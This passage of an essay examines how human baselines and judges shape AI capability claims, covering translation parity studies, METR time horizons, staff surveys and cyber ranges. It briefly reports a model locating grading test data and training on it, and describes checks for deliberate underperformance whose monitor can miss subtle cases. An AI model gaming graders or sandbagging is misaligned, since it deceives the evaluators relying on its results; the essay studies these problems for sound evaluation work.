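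If a middling open model matches experts, either expert-level help with virology is now widely available or the baseline understates what experts can do. A virologist with a failed experiment can look things up, ask a colleague and try again next week. Testing experts alone in one sitting may understate their ability, as working from clips may have done for Microsoft's transcribers. The experts' score must also come from the same questions as the model's. If the questions with images were harder for people, comparing a model's text-only score with an expert score on the full test would overstate the model's performance relative to experts.

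METR's measurements use people differently. Instead of scoring them, METR times them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They give people and models the same tasks, take the times of the people who succeed, and fit this curve to the model's results:

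p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the human time for the task, and h is the model's time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. So when t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four hours, t is two hours.

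The people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the main set of tasks, they worked on the same platform as the models, and METR recorded their screens and audio, partly to catch anyone using forbidden AI tools. On seven research engineering problems, METR allowed AI tools and gave people eight hours to score as high as they could. For tasks that take only seconds, METR timed its own employees.

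However, they did not know the code. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this mattered on a handful of real problems from one of METR's own software projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, and a contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

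Only the ratio of h to t matters in the formula, so dividing every human time by ten divides every time horizon by ten. The trend stays the same. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they would have found that with maintainers too, if maintainers were faster by the same factor on every task. But a threshold expressed in hours would move a long way. A factor of 5 to 18 is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or between 16 and 29 months of progress at that rate. A developer that promised new safeguards at "a time horizon of one week" would have to say whose week it meant. (The factor comes from very few problems in one project, so it could be quite different elsewhere.)

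Pay changed the result as well. METR gave people bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than others, which encouraged some of them to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. On the tasks lasting more than a minute, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the people themselves, it was about 1.5 hours, although the contractors could have been paid for up to eight hours per task. Bonuses can also make people more careful. In one experiment that Lippmann reviews, 26 listeners earned more when they made fewer mistakes, and they misheard only about one string of spoken digits in a thousand, even in degraded recordings.

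A reader could take the human time horizon as either 1.5 or 8 hours, and the choice changes the date of parity. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes in the paper, longer than the contractors' 1.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year, had a time horizon of 320 minutes in METR's revised figures, well short of eight hours. Kwa and colleagues consider 1.5 hours artificially low because of the payment scheme. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, nobody has a good measurement of how reliably these people could have finished long tasks if they had been paid to persist.

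There are hardly any human measurements for the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which should take a person eight hours or more. People had completed timed runs on 5 of those 31, and METR estimated the times for the rest. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Human baseline data is therefore scarcest for the strongest models, which are the ones a threshold is about.

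Rules about tools are becoming harder to set, because few professionals now work without AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents for business users, had two people attempt each task, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use the coding assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that the system under test ran on, so the comparison was between the model alone and the model with a person. On most tasks the model alone trailed the better of the two people, and on three it did no better than either person. The model's score was an average over three successful builds, which if anything favored it.

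In a 2025 position paper on human baselines, Wei and colleagues found such weaknesses throughout AI evaluation. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) summarizes their main complaints: samples that were small or drawn from whoever was available, people and models answering different questions, and no statement of uncertainty. The baselines above have some of these faults. IBM compared three transcribers, *AppSci-Bench* had two people per task, and neither Microsoft nor IBM gave a margin of error for its headline human score. Under reporting rules such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers are asked to state the number of participants, their qualifications and their resources. This would let readers spot a poor choice of participants, but developers would still need guidance on whom to choose.

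### Which people fit which threshold

A larger and more representative sample is not always a better baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, working under the same conditions as the AI. That would be a sensible baseline for a claim about human abilities in general. But no threshold in Anthropic's policy is about such people, and testing even a thousand of them would not show whether a model can replace a research team.

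For the threshold on replacing Anthropic's researchers, the baseline should be the researchers themselves, working on their own projects. Contractors would be too weak a baseline, because a model could match someone new to the code long before it matched the person who wrote it. The researchers should also keep their AI tools. If they achieve no more with the model than it does alone, it fully substitutes for them. *AppSci-Bench* has roughly this design, and its results suggest that skilled people still added something on most tasks. Anthropic would need to run the same comparison over months of research instead of an afternoon.

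No tester could recruit enough of the world-leading specialists that the novel-weapons threshold refers to. Testers can recruit ordinary virologists, and a model that does clearly worse than they do on relevant work is unlikely to replace someone much better. If the model does as well as they do, it may still be unable to replace the specialist, so the developer needs stronger evidence. In that case IBM's method is the one to copy, with people chosen for past performance, given plenty of time, and checked by a colleague. Such a baseline also makes the threshold harder to reach, which is a reason for caution about using it alone.

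For the known-weapons threshold, testers should run an uplift trial with novices, randomly assigned to work with or without the model and given the same time and pay. METR's experience suggests paying them to keep trying, because a determined attacker would not give up after an hour to earn a bonus elsewhere. If most participants in both groups quit early, the trial may show little uplift even if a patient user would have gained a lot.

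The tools available to the group without the model matter just as much. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold fixes them at the best AI models of 2023, so a trial in 2026 would have to take newer assistants away from people who use them every day. Some would work more slowly than they did in 2023 because they had lost the habit of working without help, and this would make the model look more useful than it is. Letting them keep their 2026 assistants would hide the gradual gains that the 2023 baseline is meant to detect. Testers could run both control groups and report two figures, which would cost more but separate the total uplift from the latest increase.

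## Who judges the work

Whoever scores a comparison between a model and people can't mark down errors they don't notice. Suppose that in 100 sentences a translator makes 10 obvious errors and 5 subtle ones, while a machine makes 10 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. A judge who notices every error counts 15 against 30, but a judge who notices only the obvious ones counts 10 against 10 and reports parity. A thousand more judges like the second would report parity with greater confidence, because extra ratings average out carelessness but don't make up for a skill that all the judges lack. The many crowd ratings behind Microsoft's translation claim have the same limitation.

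### Professionals and non-experts

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, put Microsoft's own translations before two kinds of judge. Two were professional Chinese-to-English translators. The other three were bilingual researchers in language technology with no translation qualifications. For each Chinese sentence they ranked three English versions: the professional translation Microsoft had commissioned, the output of Microsoft's system and the output of Google Translate. A statistical method then turned the rankings into scores, with a higher score for a version that tended to beat the others. These are the scores for the 299 sentences first written in Chinese:

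| Translation | Professionals | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.247 | 1.324 |
| Microsoft's system | 1.197 | 0.940 |
| Google Translate | −3.461 | −2.268 |

The human translation's lead over Microsoft's system was statistically significant among the professionals but not among the non-experts. The non-experts could still tell a good machine from a mediocre one. The gap they found between the two machines was 69% as wide as the one the professionals found, but the gap they found between the human and Microsoft's system was only 37% as wide. They mostly missed the small difference between the human and the better machine, which is the difference a parity claim is about.

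The professionals' rankings of some bad human translations suggest that they weren't simply favoring their own trade. An American headline about a loft getting "a cozy makeover" had been translated into Chinese and back into English as "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Both professionals and two of the three non-experts ranked this human version below the machine's, while the third non-expert called the two equally good. In another sentence, the human translator had dropped words and misspelled Los Angeles. Both professionals again preferred the machine's version, while two non-experts saw no difference.

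The professionals also agreed with each other more often. Toral and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of comparisons on which the judges agree, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. It was 0.254 for the professionals and 0.130 for the non-experts. If judges would agree by chance a third of the time, those figures mean that the professionals agreed on only about 50% of comparisons and the non-experts on only about 42%.

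With only five judges, this evidence is suggestive at best. The professionals' kappa comes from a single pair of people, and one pair of non-experts reached 0.195. Both headline figures cover only the first 18 articles, because one non-expert stopped there. Over all 49 articles, kappa was 0.265 for the professionals and 0.196 for the two remaining non-experts, a much smaller difference. Toral and colleagues also tested each group's preference separately, and finding a significant result in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ. The researchers acknowledged that having five evaluators and one language direction limits their conclusions.

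Microsoft had reasons to trust crowd workers, since earlier research had found that their pooled ratings resembled those of specialists. But Läubli and colleagues point out that this research used older, worse translation systems, and that the "specialists" were mostly people who build such systems. Judges who could rank the systems of 2012 may not be able to compare a much better system with a professional translator.

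### Marking the errors

A much larger study supports the same conclusion. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, took translations from the 2020 edition of the WMT contest and had professional translators mark every error they found, up to five per sentence, with the whole article in view. A major error cost 5 points, a minor one 1 point, a minor slip in punctuation 0.1 and a hopelessly garbled sentence 25. Other professionals and a group of crowd workers scored the same translations from 0 to 6 without marking errors. Five of the ten Chinese-to-English entries show how far the results diverged:

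| Entry | Rank from the contest's crowd workers | Crowd score (0–6) | Professional score (0–6) | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | not rated | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9th of 9 | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1st | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP | 8th | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| Online-B | 5th | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

The contest's crowd workers ranked a human translation last, while the professionals ranked both human translations highest. The judges' skill is not the only possible explanation, because the contest's raters compared each translation with a human reference instead of the Chinese original. The two middle columns isolate skill better, because both groups used the same scale and saw the same source text. The crowd rated a machine highest, by 0.02 points, while the professionals rated the better human translation 0.31 points above the best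 machine. The professionals gave three ratings per sentence and the crowd gave one, but extra ratings mainly reduce noise.

Professionals differ in strictness, too. On the Chinese articles, the most lenient marked an average of 3.50 error points per sentence and the strictest 6.27, a wider gap than the one between people and machines. Freitag and colleagues kept this from distorting the ranking by having each professional mark all ten versions of an article. If the most lenient had marked only VolcTrans and the strictest only Human A, the machine would have scored better, with roughly 3.6 error points against 4.3. A safety tester who sends the model's work to one expert and the human baseline to another could get the ranking wrong in the same way.

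### Guessing who made the errors

Judges can also try to identify who did the work instead of rating its quality. At a speech-processing conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed attendees a reference transcript and two flawed ones, one by Microsoft's system and one by its professional transcribers, and asked which of the two was the human's. Attendees chose correctly in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 12% of the time.

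The result shows that the two kinds of error looked much alike to the attendees who played, most of whom had some background in the field. It does not show that the transcripts were equally good, because a transcript could be far worse and still look human. Some attendees identified the human transcript by its misspellings. Stolcke and Droppo called the experiment informal. They had not recruited the players, who could take as many turns as they liked, and technical problems prevented them from playing the recordings.

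A 53% success rate also doesn't show that nobody could tell the two transcribers apart. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 58%, even if every trial is treated as independent. If 53% were the true rate, a single guess would be nearly worthless, but a judge who made 1,000 guesses about the same two transcribers and went with the majority would be right about 97% of the time. Short fragments can hide a difference that a longer sample would reveal.

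### Expert panels

Anthropic reported a similar comparison in its biological assessments of Claude Mythos 5.1. Five biologists, each working with someone skilled at using language models, spent 16 hours planning how to protect crops from an engineered pathogen. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease. Their plans scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the generalists' plans. Anthropic took this to mean that generalists with the model had largely closed the gap in expertise.

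That is plausible, but it is also plausible that the graders missed important differences between the plans. For instance, the specialists noticed that several resistance genes acted on connected pathways, a tradeoff the model had not flagged. A grader who also missed this tradeoff would give no credit for noticing it. The sample of five plans is also very small. There are only ten ways to pick two plans from five, so someone guessing at random would sort them perfectly one time in ten.

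Testers could check the graders by including plans of known quality, much as Microsoft included damaged translations. A biological assessment could include a plan by a recognized specialist and a copy of it with a serious but subtle flaw. If the graders score those two alike, their failure to tell the model's plan from a specialist's is weak evidence that the model's plan is as good.

In the same assessment, outside experts rated how much the model would help with weapons development, from 0 for nothing beyond textbooks to 4 for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, a 3 on that scale, and a third gave it a 0. Their average would be 2, a score none of them gave. The chemists may have differed in strictness, they may have asked the model different questions, or one may have been less skilled at using it, and each explanation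 would call for a different response. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4.

Unskilled judges can err in either direction. In translation, missed errors made the machine's work look as good as a professional's. In a weapons assessment, missed errors make the model look more capable than it is, which leads to unnecessary safeguards. Anthropic's reviewers found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward. It is more dangerous for a judge to underrate the model by failing to recognize the value of a correct and rare insight. Few experts could supply the kind of information that earns a 4, so a panel needs some members who could recognize it.

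### AI graders

Experts are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use models or programs to do the grading. In Freitag and colleagues' data, almost all the automatic scoring programs from the 2020 contest came closer to the professionals' ranking of machine translation systems than the contest's own human raters did. The programs' average agreement with the professionals was 0.637 for English to German and 0.443 for Chinese to English, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. When human translations were added to the list, it fell to 0.123 and 0.159. The programs could help a developer choose between two systems, but they were nearly useless for comparing a system with a person. They are primitive next to today's models, but today's graders could fail in the same way, even if they have a good record at ranking models.

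Grading is easier when the grader has the correct answer. Anthropic's CoBench gives a model a past snapshot of the company's systems and asks it to find the cause of a real fault. An AI grader then compares the model's diagnosis with the cause Anthropic had identified. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and counts Mythos 5.1's lower score as evidence that it cannot replace them. That inference depends on the grader accepting correct diagnoses. If it rejected one in five because the wording was unfamiliar, even a model that diagnosed every fault correctly would score only 80%. Anthropic could replace its estimate with a measured score by having some of its own engineers diagnose faults they had not seen and running their answers through the same grader.

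Other grading has used the wrong criteria. Anthropic plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, because the test's automatic scoring can reject valid designs and pass ones that would not yield a working virus. A capable model can also exploit a grader. In a forecasting task, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview had located the test data used for grading and trained its forecasting model on that data. The company excluded such attempts and had people check the top scores.

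Human checks work best when they cover answers the grader accepted as well as those it flagged. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage on how Anthropic checked that model for deliberate underperformance. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored transcripts for suspicious signs, and a researcher reviewed the ones it flagged. This review catches false alarms but not suspicious transcripts that the grader missed. Anthropic acknowledged that subtle cases could go undetected. It also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own tests and to analyze the results. Anthropic judged the risk from this small for Opus 4.6 but expects the problem to grow.

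### Staff surveys

To assess the AI research threshold, Anthropic has relied heavily on asking its employees. Its system cards have had a section on an internal survey of model use since at least Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The survey became more important as the automated tests stopped being informative. For Opus 4.6, in February 2026, the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, then or in the near future.

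That unanimity came only after follow-up conversations, as METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows. The key question was whether the model could serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five of the 16 respondents chose a higher one. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly gave the lower answer.

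Several features of this design favored a reassuring result. The survey would have produced the same result whether all 16 employees had put the chance at 40% or at 1%. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested danger, so it could correct misunderstandings that overstated the risk but not those that understated it. Anthropic also told employees at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR saw no sign that the follow-up had put strong pressure on anyone, though METR had received only summaries.

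METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based that judgment on its own tests and months of public use. It considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, answer options such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage, and a statement of how long each person had used the model.

Two months later, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months' work on the surrounding software. This time Anthropic did not follow up, although it suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. It had also just replaced its entry-level threshold, so even a confident yes would not have meant that the model had reached the new one. The company found the answers consistent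 with the model not being a replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, objected that the useful question is whether the answers rule out its being one, and they do not. (The published sentence has one "not" too many, as a reader pointed out, but the argument is clear.)

Anthropic's main reason for placing Mythos Preview below the threshold was a judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its scaling policy, based on talking to employees and watching their work. The company admitted that it was hard to show others the basis for this judgment. It did publish some of the model's failures. In one, a user asked twice for fact-checking and still found errors in a tutorial the model had written. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky measurement. These examples are better evidence than a vote because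 readers can see what went wrong, but Anthropic chose them, and they don't show how often such failures occur.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR distrusts such surveys partly because of its own experiment. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Willison, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects with and without AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but according to Dubach (2026), the developers believed that AI had cut the time they took by 20%.

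The slowdown found in the first trial is out of date. In a follow-up with later tools, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took developers from that trial 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger because the developers who expected most from AI were dropping out. Dubach notes in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, according to an account quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one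 task hard to define. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) therefore calls the method unreliable now, but concludes that newer models do speed developers up.

The first trial remains good evidence that people can be wrong about the direction of an effect on their own work. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's surveys, where employees judged what a model could do rather than how much time it had saved them. If staff overestimate AI in the same way, a survey in which nobody thinks it can replace a researcher is more reassuring than it looks. But they could also underestimate what a model would do with better tools, particularly if they have hardly used it, and METR is especially skeptical of their judgment on that point. Anthropic's surveys suggest a bias toward overestimating speed. On average, its technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive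 as they would be without AI, which METR suspects was too high.

### When self-report is good enough

Employees can reliably report which task they gave a model, whether they used the result and where they had to step in. They know much less about how long the work would have taken without the model, or what it could do with a more skilled user. A safety assessment can accept reports of what happened more or less as they stand, particularly if logs back them up, but reports about time saved or what the model could do are estimates and should be accompanied by measurements.

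The amount of proof a self-report needs also depends on how the developer wants to use it. If several employees think a model can replace a colleague, the developer can reasonably strengthen its safeguards while it investigates. If they all think it can't, that alone should not clear the model, because wrongly clearing it could do much more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. Anthropic did the reverse when it asked only the five employees who had given worrying answers to clarify them. It should have also questioned some of the unworried employees and published the original answers alongside the revised ones.

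A developer can also test how accurately its employees judge a model. It could have them estimate the time saved on a random sample of tasks, some done with the new model and some with its predecessor, and compare the estimates with measured times. People who refuse to work without AI might accept the older model, and counting the work finished in a week would avoid the problem of timing several agents at once. Forecasts are even easier to check. Anthropic asked in February what Opus 4.6 might do within three months. If it had recorded a percentage from each person and checked the forecasts in May, it would have learned whose forecasts deserved weight in the next survey.

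## What is tested: parts or whole tasks, easy or representative material

Even expert judges can only mark errors that the test material reveals. Microsoft's raters scored single sentences in random order, so they could not notice a mistake that shows only when adjacent sentences are read together. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, measured the effect of this by having professional translators judge the same two translations both as single sentences and as whole articles.

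### Sentences and whole articles

The researchers paired Microsoft's commissioned human translation with the output of Combo-6, Microsoft's best system. They used only articles first written in Chinese, which averaged about eight sentences. Four translators saw the Chinese original and judged adequacy, and four others saw only the English and judged fluency. For each item, the translators picked the better version or called a tie. To catch careless judges, the researchers scrambled most of the words in one version of a few items.

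| Judged for | Unit | Preferred human | Preferred machine | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 86 | 103 | 19 |
| Adequacy | Article | 104 | 74 | 22 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 106 | 66 | 36 |
| Fluency | Article | 99 | 44 | 57 |

Judges of adequacy slightly preferred the machine translation when they rated single sentences, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On whole articles, they preferred the human translation in 104 of 178 choices, excluding ties, a statistically significant lead. These judges were professionals with almost 14 years of experience on average, so expertise alone was not enough to detect the difference from single sentences. The professionals in Toral and colleagues' study did prefer the human translation, but they had read the sentences in order and could see the Chinese sentences before and after each one.

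One six-sentence article was about an app called 微信挪车, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. Combo-6 translated each sentence separately and gave the app three different names, "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A judge who sees only one sentence has little reason to object to "WeChat Move", which is a plausible app name, or to "WeChat mobile", which reads even more naturally, as if it meant the phone version of WeChat. An adequacy judge could catch "Twitter" by checking the Chinese, which a fluency judge doesn't see. Anyone reading the whole article has to work out whether the names refer to three apps. Judges who rate single sentences cannot penalize that inconsistency, however many of them take part, because no single sentence contains it.

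Other errors of this kind are just as hard to see when each sentence is read alone. Läubli and colleagues (2020) describe a machine translation in which a Hong Kong festival is the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. In another, a female Olympic shooter first has "his family" and then talks about "their hard work".

Errors that were visible only in context and fitted no other category appeared in 12 of 150 machine-translated sentences and in 6 of the same 150 in the commissioned human translation. The difference was not statistically significant. If such errors fell at random, even an 8% rate per sentence would put at least one in about half of all eight-sentence articles from the machine (1 − 0.92⁸ ≈ 0.49), compared with 28% of the human translator's.

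Some translators were given sentences from articles they also judged whole, so the researchers discarded the sentence judgments of half the translators. This weakens the comparison between sentences and articles, because the sentence figures come from two people in each group and the article figures from four. If those two happened to be unusually favourable to machine translation, part of the shift would be due to who was judging. However, Läubli and colleagues saw the same tendency within individual translators, and a shift in adequacy this large would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.01, treating every choice as independent).

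Testing whole articles does not always favor human translators. The machine did better on adequacy against the second vendor's human translation when raters judged whole articles than when they judged single sentences.

Testers usually have judges rate single sentences because rating a whole article takes about as long as rating all its sentences, but produces one data point instead of eight. This was reasonable while machine translations were full of errors that anyone could see in a single sentence, but it became a bad choice when the remaining errors were mostly subtle.

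### Exercises and complete projects

A model in a safety test may likewise do well on questions or short exercises but fail at the whole project they are part of. Some of the best evidence on this difference comes from programming. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the patch.

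METR (2026) had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and that the projects had in fact accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of those, so METR scaled the models' results to match:

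adjusted rate = share of the model's patches accepted / share of people's patches accepted

A model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate of 34/68, or 50%. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower on this measure than on the automatic tests. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project. Some did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

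The 68% is a rough figure because, with 47 patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The adjusted rate for the model in the example would be 63% at the low end of that range and 43% at the high end. METR also stresses that it did not compare people and models on equal terms. The models had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor would have revised the patch after the maintainer's comments. The study also predates the current models.

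Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that because project members wrote the tests to check one specific change, a different but valid solution may fail. METR looked for this by having maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 problems, so in METR's sample the tests were mostly too lenient.

What these results mean for safety depends on the threshold. If a developer wants to know whether a model could replace its research staff, code that colleagues refuse to use is a real shortcoming. But a criminal breaking into a network only needs code that works, so for a cybersecurity threshold, a tester should judge a patch by whether it solves the problem, not by how well it is written.

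Cybersecurity testers have an advantage here because they can build a complete target and see whether the model gets in. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the institute's first two ranges. The Last Ones involves a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower involves a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

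The institute also has a larger collection of self-contained exercises, each about finding and exploiting a particular weakness. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the exercises that should take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. On the complete ranges, both models failed much of the time, even though they could use up to forty times as much text to reason and act. The range results since spring 2026, including those on a harder range called Zero Energy, are:

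| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Simple arithmetic explains how a model can be nearly perfect on parts and unreliable on the whole. If a task has n steps and the model completes each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability

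P = pⁿ

A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would complete a 32-step task 72% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete it only 19% of the time. To solve The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, in 60% of attempts, a model would need a success rate of 98.4% per step. To solve it in 30% of attempts, it would need 96.3%. Testing the steps one at a time would give these two models almost identical scores, even though one would complete the whole task twice as often. Real attacks don't follow this calculation exactly, since a model can retry a failed step or find a way around it, and some steps are much harder than others. Mythos Preview, for example, did worse on the range with 7 steps than on the one with 32.

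The AI Security Institute reported the Zero Energy results on December 1, 2026. The designers of earlier ranges had left a weak route for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none. It took five months to build, and the institute had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) notes that the institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public versions allow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

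In the spring, a developer could have argued for lighter safeguards because even the best models completed a whole attack only some of the time. By the autumn, two models were succeeding in every completed run on a harder range, so the argument would have failed within months. Failure on a whole task is also reassuring only if the model works alone, since a person with some skill might supply the one step it keeps getting wrong.

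Even a range covers only part of an attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits the institute described. Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security team to notice and respond. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, as if an attacker had already gained a foothold.

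That mistake matters for the threshold. Besides finding and exploiting unknown flaws, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity by devising and carrying out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from only a high-level goal. The institute considers that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating of both Astra models. The results are strong evidence under this second definition, because the tested task closely matches its wording. But an end-to-end attack starts with breaking in from outside, which the models did not have to do. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

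Scoring rules can make parts look easier still. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once, but its average success rate on longer attack scenarios was 59%. Those figures cannot be compared directly, because "at least once" is a much easier standard. A model with a 25% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt will solve it at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. The right standard depends on the attacker. Someone who can try repeatedly without being noticed needs only one success, while someone who gets caught after the first failure needs a reliable model.

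Exercises are still useful for ruling a capability out. If a model cannot perform a step that the whole task requires, and nobody else can perform it either, the model will fail at the task. Exercises are also easy to run in large numbers, and they show which skill is missing, whereas a failed range run may show only that something went wrong. But once a model passes nearly all the exercises, evaluators need a test of the complete task to learn much more.

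### Sentences that were translations already

A test that uses whole articles can still give a misleading result if the articles are unrepresentative. Microsoft's claim was about translating Chinese news, but only 1,001 of the 2,001 Chinese sentences in its test came from Chinese articles. The contest organizers had translated the other 1,000 from English articles so that one set could serve for both directions. Microsoft's system was therefore translating these sentences back into English. One of them was the "cozy makeover" headline, which came back as "A comfortable makeover was provided."

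Text that is itself a translation, known as translationese, tends to be simpler than text written originally in that language, so Toral and colleagues expected it to be easier for a machine. They split their judges' rankings by the language in which each sentence first appeared:

| Translation | All sentences | First written in Chinese | First written in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.587 | 1.939 | 0.772 |
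| Microsoft's system | 1.231 | 1.199 | 1.059 |
| Google Translate | −2.819 | −3.144 | −1.832 |

The human translation was significantly better on text originally written in Chinese. The machine translation was slightly better on text that had been translated into Chinese from English, but not significantly.

To check that the Chinese in the translated half really was simpler, Toral and colleagues counted how varied its vocabulary was. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words:

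TTR = different words / all words

The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words keep recurring, so the comparison used samples of about 22,270 words each. The ratio was 0.193 for the original Chinese and 0.171 for the translated text, a difference of 13%. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the two halves also covered different subjects and the sample that the five judges ranked contained only eight articles first written in English.

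The same split changes Microsoft's result. Toral and colleagues reanalyzed Microsoft's published ratings, allowing for sentence length and differences between raters. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored about 5 points higher than the machine on the 100-point scale. This lead was not quite statistically significant in a model of all the sentences (p = 0.06), but it was significant in a model of only the originally Chinese ones. The lead disappeared on sentences that had been translated into Chinese from English. Microsoft's system scored more than 6 points higher on these translated sentences than on the original Chinese, and Google's more than 10 points higher, while the human translator's score hardly changed.

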